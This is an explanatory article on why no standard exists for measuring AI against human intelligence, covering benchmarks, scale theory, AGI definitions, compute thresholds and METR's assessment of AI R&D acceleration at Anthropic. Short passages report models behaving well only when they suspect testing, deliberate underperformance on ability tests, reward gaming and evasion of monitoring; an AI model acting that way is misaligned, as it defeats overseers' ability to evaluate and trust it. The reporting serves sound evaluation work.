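# Measuring and classifying artificial intelligence against human intelligence, and why no standard exists

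## What a shared measure or classification would have to do

People have compared artificial intelligence (AI) with human intelligence since the field began, partly to show progress and partly to explain to outsiders what machines can and cannot do. The usual tool today is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers have published hundreds of benchmarks, but no test, scale or classification is generally accepted for comparing an AI system with a person.

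In *Mapping Intelligence*, Bhatnagar, Alexandrova and colleagues (2018) attributed this to missing tools. They argued that the field could not properly evaluate, compare or classify its own systems, whereas the empirical sciences have many measurements and taxonomies. AI researchers had compared their machines to earwigs and rats without specifying which of the rat's abilities they meant. Forecasts had also been unreliable. In 1994 Steven Pinker thought the jobs of gardeners, receptionists and cooks were secure for decades, but by 2018 perception and action looked like the easier things to automate.

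Most of that diagnosis still holds. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, finds no clear framework for measuring progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs international surveys of human skills, similarly wrote in *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* (2025) that "no systematic framework comprehensively measures AI capabilities" in a form that policy makers can use. Both organisations propose their own frameworks, so they had some interest in finding a gap, but a count of published work also supports their view. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 reviewers read 445 papers from 2018 to 2024 that introduced benchmarks for language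 models, the systems behind chatbots. Only 32.4% of the papers compared results with a human baseline (the performance of a sample of people on the same test), and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

Since 2018, a few partial measures have caught on. One that is widely quoted is the time horizon used by METR, an evaluation organisation. It is the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues credit it with tying AI progress to a unit that means something to people. They add that it does not yet put different mental abilities on a single scale, and that its human sample is very specific.

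### An instrument, a map and a classification

"Evaluate, compare and classify" covers three different needs. A measuring instrument gives a system a value. A map places many systems in one space, showing which are close together and which regions are empty. A classification sorts systems into kinds by a rule. Having one of these does not provide the others. For example, a library can classify all its books without measuring how good they are, and a thermometer can measure an object's temperature without identifying what kind of object it is.

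Many maps of minds existed by 2018, but most contained no data. Bhatnagar and colleagues compared a 2016 plot by Murray Shanahan, which spreads a wide range of minds over the axes "human-likeness" and "consciousness", with a 2007 plot of test results on physical and social tasks, which covers only human children, chimpanzees and orangutans. They proposed an atlas of intelligence, a shared repository of test results for people, animals and machines, to combine the breadth of the first plot with the data of the second. But few test batteries work across species or across kinds of AI, so there was little to put in it. The lack of tests also limits classification. Biologists can sort organisms by their genes, but a scheme that also includes software has to rely mostly on behaviour, so tests that can compare behaviour have to come first.

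### What two percentages leave out

Suppose a system scores 90% on test A and 60% on test B, and people average 70% on both. Is the system better or worse than a person?

If an AI system scores 90% on test A and 60% on test B, while people score 70% on both, the system's higher average, 75% against 70%, suggests that it is better. But that result depends on which tests were included. Adding a second test just like B lowers the system's average to 70%, level with people, and adding a third such test lowers it to 67.5%.

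Another common practice is to divide the system's score by the human score, which gives 129% on A and 86% on B. Bhatnagar and colleagues call this way of plotting results Ptolemaic, because it fixes people at 100% on every test. The ratio also depends on whether one counts correct answers or mistakes. The same scores on test A show that the system gets 29% more answers right than people do and that it makes a third as many mistakes.

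The human average also hides how widely people's scores vary. If the average on test A is 70%, a system that scores 90% could beat everyone or only a minority. It beats everyone if each person scored exactly 70%, but only three people in ten if those three scored zero and the other seven scored 100%. The average also depends on who took the test, and Romero and colleagues complain that many AI papers use whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators and online crowd workers.

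Finally, the percentages don't measure how hard the questions were. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, writes that a system scoring 80% is probably better than one scoring 50% on the same test, but both may be poor if the questions were trivial. He distinguishes performance, the score on a particular test, from capability, or ability, which is what the system can do across tasks of a kind. For a maze-solving program, performance is the share of mazes it solves. The size of the largest maze it solves reliably is closer to an ability, because it stays the same when the test is changed to use easier mazes.

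### Constructs and validity

Psychologists use the word construct for a quality, such as reasoning or memory, that they cannot observe directly and must infer from behaviour. Construct validity, a term that goes back to Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl in 1955, is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is said to measure. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that it matters outside psychology because users care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark.

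A score can misrepresent the ability it is meant to measure for mundane reasons. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score is a poor guide to how well a language model will handle large numbers. A benchmark may also require answers in a strict format, as 21.1% of those in the review did, so that a system that reasons correctly but formats its answers badly loses marks for reasoning.

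Evidence that a test is valid includes scores that correlate with scores on other tests of the same construct, but not with scores on tests of unrelated ones, and that predict how the test-taker later performs outside the test. Of the benchmark papers in the review, 53.4% offered some evidence of validity. Most defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested. These figures are approximate, since reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately. Even good evidence from human test-takers may not apply to machines, a problem of what psychologists call measurement invariance.

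It also matters what is tested. A language model usually reaches its users with instructions, tools and other software around it. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole package, but they concede that the intelligence credited to a model would then depend on what surrounds it, as if a person became more intelligent when given a calculator. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, adds that reliability in the classical sense means that repeated measurements of an unchanged thing agree, whereas AI systems change through further training, and not always visibly.

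### What kind of number a score is

From 1932, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated whether human sensation could be measured, and in 1940 its 19 members still disagreed widely. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that measuring means assigning numerals to things according to rules, and that different rules produce different kinds of scale. Of the four kinds, the weakest is the nominal scale, where numbers serve only as labels, like those on football shirts, and the other three matter more here.

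| Scale | What the numbers convey | Changes that leave the scale intact | Familiar example | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order only | Any renumbering that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | The OECD's five levels for each ability |
| Interval | Order and equal differences | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Celsius temperature | Ability in an item response model (below) |
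| Ratio | Order, equal differences and equal ratios, with a true zero | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length, duration | Human working time for a task |

The type of scale limits what arithmetic can be done with its numbers. It is wrong to call 20 °C twice as warm as 10 °C, because in Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50. On an ordinal scale, even averages are unreliable. If one system is at level 3 on two abilities and another is at levels 1 and 5, both average 3. Renumbering the top level from 5 to 10 is legitimate because it keeps the order, but it raises the second system's average to 5.5.

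Stevens was willing to allow such averages. He thought most psychological scales, including intelligence scales, were ordinal, but that treating them as interval scales often gave fruitful results. Some statisticians dislike his whole scheme. Almost fifty years later, Velleman and Wilkinson objected in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that its users ignored both the early criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. Whoever is right, percentages are hard to interpret as measures of ability. A score of 80% means twice as many correct answers as 40%, but the ability behind it may be twice as great, slightly greater, or greater by almost any other amount.

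Even an ordinal scale needs an order to represent. In the mathematical account that Perrier draws on, measuring means mapping things and a relation between them, such as "is at least as capable as", onto numbers and the relation "is at least as large as". The system with 90% and 60% does better than people on test A and worse on test B. Until someone decides which test counts, or how much each counts, there is no order between the system and people that a single number could represent.

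### Norms and criteria

A norm-referenced score, such as IQ, compares the test-taker with a population, while a criterion-referenced score, such as a driving test result, shows what the test-taker can do regardless of how others perform. The psychologist Robert Glaser drew the distinction in 1963. ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* recounts that during the Second World War he had tested trainee bomber crews with methods designed to compare them with one another. He came to question whether such methods suit effective instruction, since a ranking is of little interest if everyone has learned to do the job.

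Burden argues that AI systems do not form a stable population to use as a norm, because only a few exist at the frontier, the frontier keeps moving, and nobody knows how similar two systems would be if a developer repeated the training. Using people as the norm avoids this problem. Burnell and colleagues propose reporting the percentage of a representative sample of adults that a system outscores on each ability. But two systems that both outscore the entire sample get the same result, however far apart they are. The term "superhuman" is also ambiguous. In the glossary of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), it covers both performance above the average person and performance above the best one. Burden notes that it could also mean better than the average expert, or better than all of humanity together.

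Criterion-referenced scales need not run out in this way, but they require a much better understanding of the thing measured, and each tends to have its own unit. Romero and colleagues mention short-term memory, which a tester can score by how many two-digit numbers a person retains. That count cannot be converted into, for example, a level of metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. Scales are commensurate when people can compare their values because they share a unit or a reference point. James Watt's horsepower made this possible for power, and it can now describe the power of both a mill and a light bulb. The metre, too, began as an agreed fraction of the distance from the pole to the equator. Such units are conventions, and Romero and colleagues see no objection in principle to agreeing on some for mental abilities, with the human population as the reference.

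### Item response models and factor analysis

Examiners already have a method for comparing people who sat different tests. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that give each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty on the same scale. A basic version is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ−b)))

Here P is the probability that a particular test-taker answers a particular question correctly, θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and e is a constant, about 2.718. The question's discrimination, a, is how steeply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty. If θ = 1, b = 0 and a = 1, the exponent is −1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and P is 1/1.37, or 73%. With a unchanged, the same test-taker has a 50% chance on a question with b = 1 and a 27% chance on one with b = 2.

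If two tests share enough questions or enough test-takers, an analyst can estimate all the abilities and difficulties together. Someone who scored 60% on a hard test may then be rated more able than someone who scored 90% on an easy one. The scale has no true zero, because only the difference between ability and difficulty, θ − b, enters the formula, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes nothing. Analysts usually set the zero at the sample's average and the unit by its spread, which makes scores depend on a reference group again. When that group consists of AI models, as in some earlier work, Romero and colleagues consider the reference point too volatile to be useful.

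The 90% and the 60% also look odd under the model. Suppose a person scores 70% on both tests. If one ability lies behind both, the system's result on A implies that it has more of that ability than the person, and its result on B implies that it has less. These results conflict for any positive values of a and any values of b. Leaving luck aside, either the tests call on different abilities, or one of them measures something else in the machine, perhaps because its questions leaked into the training data.

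Factor analysis is the standard way to estimate how many abilities a set of tests measures. The analyst starts with a table of each person's score on each test and computes how strongly each pair of tests correlates. Suppose scores in algebra, geometry and physics correlate strongly, as do scores on three vocabulary tests, but the mathematical and verbal scores are only loosely related. Two hidden factors may then account for the correlations among all six tests. The analyst looks for a small number of factors that reproduces the pattern and estimates each test's loadings, which measure how strongly it is tied to each factor. A factor that accounts for much of the correlation among all the tests is called a general factor. The analyst must use judgement to name the factors, and this step can introduce mistakes.

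With AI, the most likely mistake is to treat model size as general intelligence. Kearns applied factor analysis to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, and found a dominant factor that appeared to reflect model size, the number of adjustable parameters in each model. Bigger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so scores on most tests rise together when the data include both small and large models. Human populations have no counterpart to this. Labelling that factor "general intelligence" would largely amount to reporting parameter counts, which developers know without any testing.

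## Why the absence matters for judging progress and harm

Investors, regulators and AI developers have to act on judgements about how capable AI systems are, even without an agreed measure. In 2026 they publicly disagreed about whether AGI existed, which models needed regulating and how fast the technology was improving.

### Whether AGI has arrived

On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He was congratulating OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, on its new model GPT-6 Astra, which he said had been trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2026). He had already made the same claim about AGI in March, to the podcaster Lex Fridman. According to TechSpot (2026), his evidence then was the popularity of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Kahn (2026) pointed out at the time, in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says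 ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, that the term had no universally accepted definition.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, responded within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. He also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang clearly did, since Nvidia sells the chips, and he promised 400,000 more of them along with the announcement, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). At OpenAI, president Greg Brockman declared the start of the "AGI era", while chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on the day of Huang's post.

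In August 2025 Forrester, a research and advisory firm, had defined AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. By that definition it judged Astra to be AGI, though only just. Its main evidence was ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar games on which earlier frontier models had scored about 1%. Astra scored 62.7% when run with the organisers' software and 99.9% with OpenAI's, which improved its memory. However, Astra loses what it has learned when a session ends, and Forrester considered its collaboration weak. The firm's lowest stage of AGI also requires only effective work in one domain under close supervision, which fits poorly with a definition based on action across domains.

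Forrester accused Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped develop a definition of AGI, but now argued from ten requirements in a bet he had made, and Forrester thought several of them described superintelligence.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines how much the verdict that a system is AGI depends on the definition. It takes the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checks it against six kinds of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025.

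| What the definition counts | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Upheld |
| Place in a scheme of capabilities | Not upheld |
| Profile of scores on a psychological test battery | Not upheld |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | Not upheld |
| Replacement of human labour | Undecided without evidence on jobs |
| Nothing, because the term does not allow a yes or no | No verdict |

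Aguilera Briones concludes that these definitions measure different quantities, so more evidence about the systems won't necessarily bring their supporters to agree. The exercise is limited because one person chose, sorted and scored the definitions, and nobody has yet repeated the scoring independently. At least one verdict is also out of date. The evidence on learning new skills included a 2025 competition in which the best entry solved 24% of the private puzzles in an earlier ARC-AGI test, and Astra's results are far better. But the definitions still give different verdicts on a system like Astra. The psychological approach marked earlier models down heavily for poor long-term memory storage, and it would presumably also mark down a model that forgets what it learned in each session.

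Forecasts also depend on wording. In surveys that Aguilera Briones cites, experts gave even odds that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but they gave the full automation of labour even odds only by 2116. These forecasts predate the advances of 2026, so the dates are of little use now, but two questions that sound alike still produced answers 69 years apart. Wording also matters in practice, because some contracts give companies rights that begin or end when AGI arrives.

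### Computing power as a stand-in for ability

Regulators can avoid the argument over definitions by measuring the computation used to train a model. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (additions and multiplications), the European Union's AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk and places extra duties on its provider. Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 103 to 306 models would exceed that threshold by the end of 2028.

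A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, without an agreed definition of intelligence. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends compute thresholds as a first filter for identifying models that may be risky. Regulators then use evaluations and risk assessments to decide what else to require. The paper also recommends updating the thresholds and adding other measures as the technology changes.

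The filter works only while computing power, or compute, tracks ability. According to Epoch AI, a research group, it tracked ability fairly well when officials drafted the Act. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, then took 90–99% of all training compute, and more of it reliably produced stronger models. Developers have since come to rely also on training models on the outputs of stronger ones, generating artificial training data, and adding further training in reasoning. These methods can use a lot of compute that the rules often don't count.

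Better algorithms also make a fixed compute threshold less effective. Suppose developers halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 4 × 10^25 operations to train today is above the European threshold of 10^25. Three years later, an equally able model would take only 5 × 10^24 operations, so the rule would no longer cover it.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published by Anthropic on 4 December 2026, the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of its Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He added that some of them had advanced the frontier and that outsiders had typically overestimated their compute. Many had used far less than 10^26, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the post. This suggests that regulators cannot rely on outside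 estimates and need the developer's own count, but it does not show that the models fall below the European line of 10^25.

Kaplan was responding to a different stand-in, pretraining loss, which Pachocki had proposed in November that developers use to compare their models and include in shared safety standards. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. Unlike a count of operations, it reflects gains in efficiency. But thezvi objects in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining, and that it varies with the data and with how each developer's software divides text into units. On OpenAI's chart, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, although almost three years separate them.

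Kaplan compared the loss of several models with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that pools many benchmarks into one number. IT之家 gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. This is because of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers or actions and can raise its ability a great deal without changing the pretraining loss.

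Kaplan also expected developers to game a limit on loss, or to do more reinforcement learning instead. Badly designed rewards in reinforcement learning can teach a model to chase scores. He would combine several checks, including ability benchmarks after all training is complete, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and auditors inside the companies. His comparison assumes that Anthropic's index measures ability better than loss does. That is easy to accept for o3 and GPT-4.5, but a regulator would need more than one company's index to set a legal threshold.

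### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic has a threshold that depends on measuring progress. Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes it as the point when Anthropic's AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

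In August 2026 the company said it had not reached this point, but it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate (Benzinga, 2026). The evidence was already thin in May, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report and found that the company's argument did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey with weaknesses in its sample size, framing and questions.

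METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, from 12 August to 29 October according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its investigators saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and efficiency, staff numbers and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes their list of sources and main findings at length.

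The central published figure compares how fast Anthropic's AECI scores rose before and after October 2025. METR estimated that they rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the old rate, the past year's gains would have taken about two years. An earlier calculation without the newest unreleased models gave 1.7. METR's overall judgement, based on more than the index, was a doubling of speed on well-specified tasks, but its researchers would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

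They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Their best guess, which they called very uncertain, was that AI use in research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Employees reported much larger gains: in informal polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. METR gave these answers little weight because people had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a company by the same factor.

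The benchmark figure cannot show whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, because the interval includes values on both sides of 2. Anthropic's August report had put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2, and METR's analysis of the company's private numbers gave 1.97, also below the threshold. But Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". The result also depends on whether the threshold counts all acceleration or only the part that AI causes. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's estimate, the speed-up from AI alone is a factor of about 1.7. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that the company had already crossed the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic later said so itself in a filing for its stock market listing, citing the current pace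 and what it expected from its next models.

The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the same benchmark scores differently. One of the models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that, Ord gets a speed-up of only 1.4. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the scores were only the part of the analysis the public could see. Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

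Seeing the redacted evidence might resolve that disagreement, but it would not solve the problem with the scale. A 1.9-fold speed-up on an index is meaningful only if each point represents the same amount of progress at the top of the index as lower down, as on an interval scale. If a developer's best score rises by 10 points in one year and 19 in the next, but each of the later points represents only half as much progress, the second year's gain equals 9.5 of the earlier points and progress has not accelerated.

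METR acknowledged that the index might exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. The index could also understate real improvement. METR noted that AI's scores on mathematics tests have not started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve Millennium Prize Problems, some of the most famous open questions in the subject.

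Other measures make some acceleration more plausible, but they do not establish how large it is. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of ability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the paper attributed to reasoning models.

Anthropic also tracks the share of its research that AI leads, meaning that AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while people oversee it. That share rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Other developers could publish the same figure, but they have no standard method for calculating it. The figure also doesn't translate directly into speed. If AI takes over a quarter of the work but people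 still have to wait for the rest, progress may be only slightly faster.

### Ability, tendency and exposure

Even an agreed scale of ability would not measure harm, which also depends on a system's tendency, meaning what it does when it has the chance. A good locksmith can open more doors than most burglars but commits fewer burglaries. Harm depends on exposure too, which covers where and how often people use the system, what they let it control, and what safeguards they put around it.

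A simple model makes the difference clear:

H = N × t × s

The expected number of harmful acts is the number of occasions on which a system could commit one, multiplied by the share of occasions on which it tries and the share of attempts that succeed. Ability mainly affects the success rate, while safeguards can reduce both the success rate and the number of occasions. Suppose system A succeeds in 80% of its attempts but tries only once in a million occasions, while system B succeeds in 20% but tries once in 10,000. Over 10 million occasions each, A is expected to commit 8 harmful acts and B 200. If people restrict B to 100,000 occasions, its expected total falls to 2. A test of ability would rank A as more dangerous in both cases, even though B is expected to commit far more harmful acts in the first.

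Evaluators still have good reason to test ability first. If a system cannot carry out an attack, s is zero and its tendencies do not matter for that attack. Greater ability can also make each successful act more damaging, which the formula leaves out. When a person asks a system to do harm, t depends on the person's intentions as well as on whether the system refuses.

*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers METR's study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR examined three subjects separately, which its *Progress Report March* (2026) describes as the models' capabilities, their alignment (roughly, whether they tend to act as their developers intend) and the monitoring around them.

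A more capable model is not necessarily more inclined to misbehave. Kaplan published scores from Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where a lower number is better. The scores improved slightly as the size of the pretrained model rose, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan warned that models' growing awareness of being tested makes such results harder to interpret, since a model may behave well because it suspects it is being watched. Ability tests have a similar weakness, because a model could deliberately do badly. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how the organisation checked for this in OpenAI's GPT-5, with AI help in reading the model's reasoning, and judged it unlikely.

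Rare events can happen often when AI agents make enough decisions. Business Today reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. The company analysed more than a billion decisions that its research and engineering agents made that month, and found that its monitoring system had blocked roughly one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. Some were presumably false alarms, so this is not a count of harmful acts. At the same rate, a test of 1,000 decisions would have about a 98% chance of producing no blocks.

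Ability shown on a benchmark may not carry over to real work. In 2025 METR found that code written by AI agents often passed every automated test but very rarely passed a manual review. In a separate trial, AI tools slowed experienced software developers by 19%. Similarly, a system that does well on test questions about an attack may still fail at the many practical steps of carrying one out.

The slowdown did not last. By February 2026, METR (2026) had data suggesting that newer models made developers materially faster, but its randomised trials could no longer reliably measure the speedup. Some developers refused to take part and others kept some of their work out of the study, so the true gain was probably larger than the data showed.

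## Scoring AI on a list of human mental abilities

Most benchmarks cover a small part of what people can do, such as programming or mathematics. For a fuller comparison, testers can list the mental abilities that people have and score an AI system on each one. Google DeepMind, the OECD and a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety have all published such proposals since 2025. Each proposal lists nine or ten abilities, but the proposals differ in which abilities they include and how they score them.

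### Why start from people

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts human tests instead of starting with a new theory of intelligence, because people are the only example of general intelligence that everyone accepts. Anyone who defines general intelligence without reference to people has to guess what its parts are, whereas psychologists have spent over a century giving people varied tests and working out which abilities explain the results.

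Using a list of human abilities also leads testers to check some they might otherwise ignore. Exams mostly test what people find hard, so they don't check whether adults can remember yesterday's conversation, which nearly all adults can. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored zero on this kind of memory in 2025.

The OECD also makes a practical case for using human abilities. They change slowly, so a scale tied to them should stay useful while AI outgrows one benchmark after another. They are also far fewer than the job tasks that economists usually list when they study automation. A modern economy has tens of thousands of these tasks, and most of them mix several abilities.

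The list of mental abilities with the most evidence behind it is Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory (CHC), which combines the work of psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It comes from factor analysis and has three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as induction or linking unrelated pieces of information. The middle layer groups narrow abilities whose scores correlate especially strongly into broad abilities, including reasoning about new problems, acquired knowledge, memory and processing speed. People who do well on one broad ability also tend to do well on the others, so the top layer is a general factor, known as g.

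CHC has shaped almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time, though some psychologists still criticize it. It is based on factor analysis, which relies on differences between people and so cannot detect an ability that everyone has to the same degree. If all adults were equally good at predicting that a dropped cup will fall, their scores on a test of that ability would not correlate with their scores on any other test. A list drawn only from CHC could therefore miss something that every person can do and a machine cannot.

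### Ten domains at 10% each

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Gary Marcus, a co-author, helped develop this definition. Another co-author, Kevin McGrew, is one of the main writers on CHC.

"A Definition of AGI" divides intelligence into ten domains, adapted from the broad abilities in Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, and gives each one 10 of the 100 available points. It splits each domain's points among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for theory of mind (working out what others believe or want), 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. The adaptation test is a card-sorting task that psychologists use with people, in which the test-taker has to infer an unstated rule from simple feedback. GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 in this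 domain, with full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction and none for adaptation.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out a probability with dice | 4 | 10 |
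| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer a sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put made-up words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
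| Speed | Choose the larger of two numbers quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

A third of GPT-5's 30-point gain came from sight and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked. Both models lost 4 points in long-term memory retrieval because they often made up facts.

The zeros for memory storage mean neither model could reliably keep what it learned from one conversation to the next. Developers work around this by feeding a model large amounts of earlier text with each request, or by letting it search a store of documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they hide the weakness. Rereading all the earlier text takes a lot of computation, and they argue that it fails for work that builds up context over days or weeks.

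The framework specifies tasks but not a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to raise a score by training on the questions, but it also means that two graders can reach different totals. The marks are also coarse, because they come in whole points and the smallest step within a domain is a tenth of that domain.

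On their project website, Hendrycks and colleagues give totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. These totals are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026, but the scoring limits how much a newer model could gain. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so AI's later work on Millennium Prize Problems cannot add a point. Perfect performance on new puzzles could add at most 3 points, because GPT-5 lost only 3 in reasoning. A newer model could gain up to 10 points in memory storage, but GPT-6 Astra would probably miss many of them because it forgets between sessions.

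This ceiling is deliberate, since the target is one well-educated adult rather than everyone's combined expertise. Even so, Hendrycks and colleagues say a score of 100% represents mastery across all the domains, which is more than a college degree requires.

### What a zero does to an average

Because the total is a simple sum, strength in one domain can make up for complete failure in another. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in memory storage scores 90%. A system that scores 89% in every domain ranks lower, although most people would find it far more useful as a general assistant.

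Hendrycks and colleagues give the 90% case themselves and recommend publishing the whole ability profile alongside the total. They also compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest components. That comparison fits badly with a total that counts every point equally, whichever ability it comes from.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the ten domain scores but averages them differently, using what mathematicians call a generalised mean:

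M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p)/n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores, written as fractions of 1, and n is the number of domains. The exponent p sets how much a strong domain can make up for a weak one. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, the weakest scores count for more. At p = 0 it is defined separately as the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the scores. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. With two domains, scored at 90% and 10%, the ordinary average is 50%, the geometric mean 30% and the harmonic mean 18%.

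Fourati does not choose a single value of p, and averages M(p) over the whole range from −1 to 1. The results for the two models are:

| Value of p | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over the range | 7% | 24% |

The calculation starts from 58% for GPT-5, one point above the published total, but this barely affects the result. The final figure of 24% depends heavily on the number used in place of zero. A true zero would make the geometric mean zero and the harmonic mean impossible to calculate, so Fourati replaces every zero with one in a million. With the published scores, this gives GPT-5 about 23%, while replacing its zero with 1% gives about 36%. Hendrycks and colleagues' marks are too coarse to show which replacement is right, because they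 go up in steps of a tenth and can't distinguish no memory from 1%.

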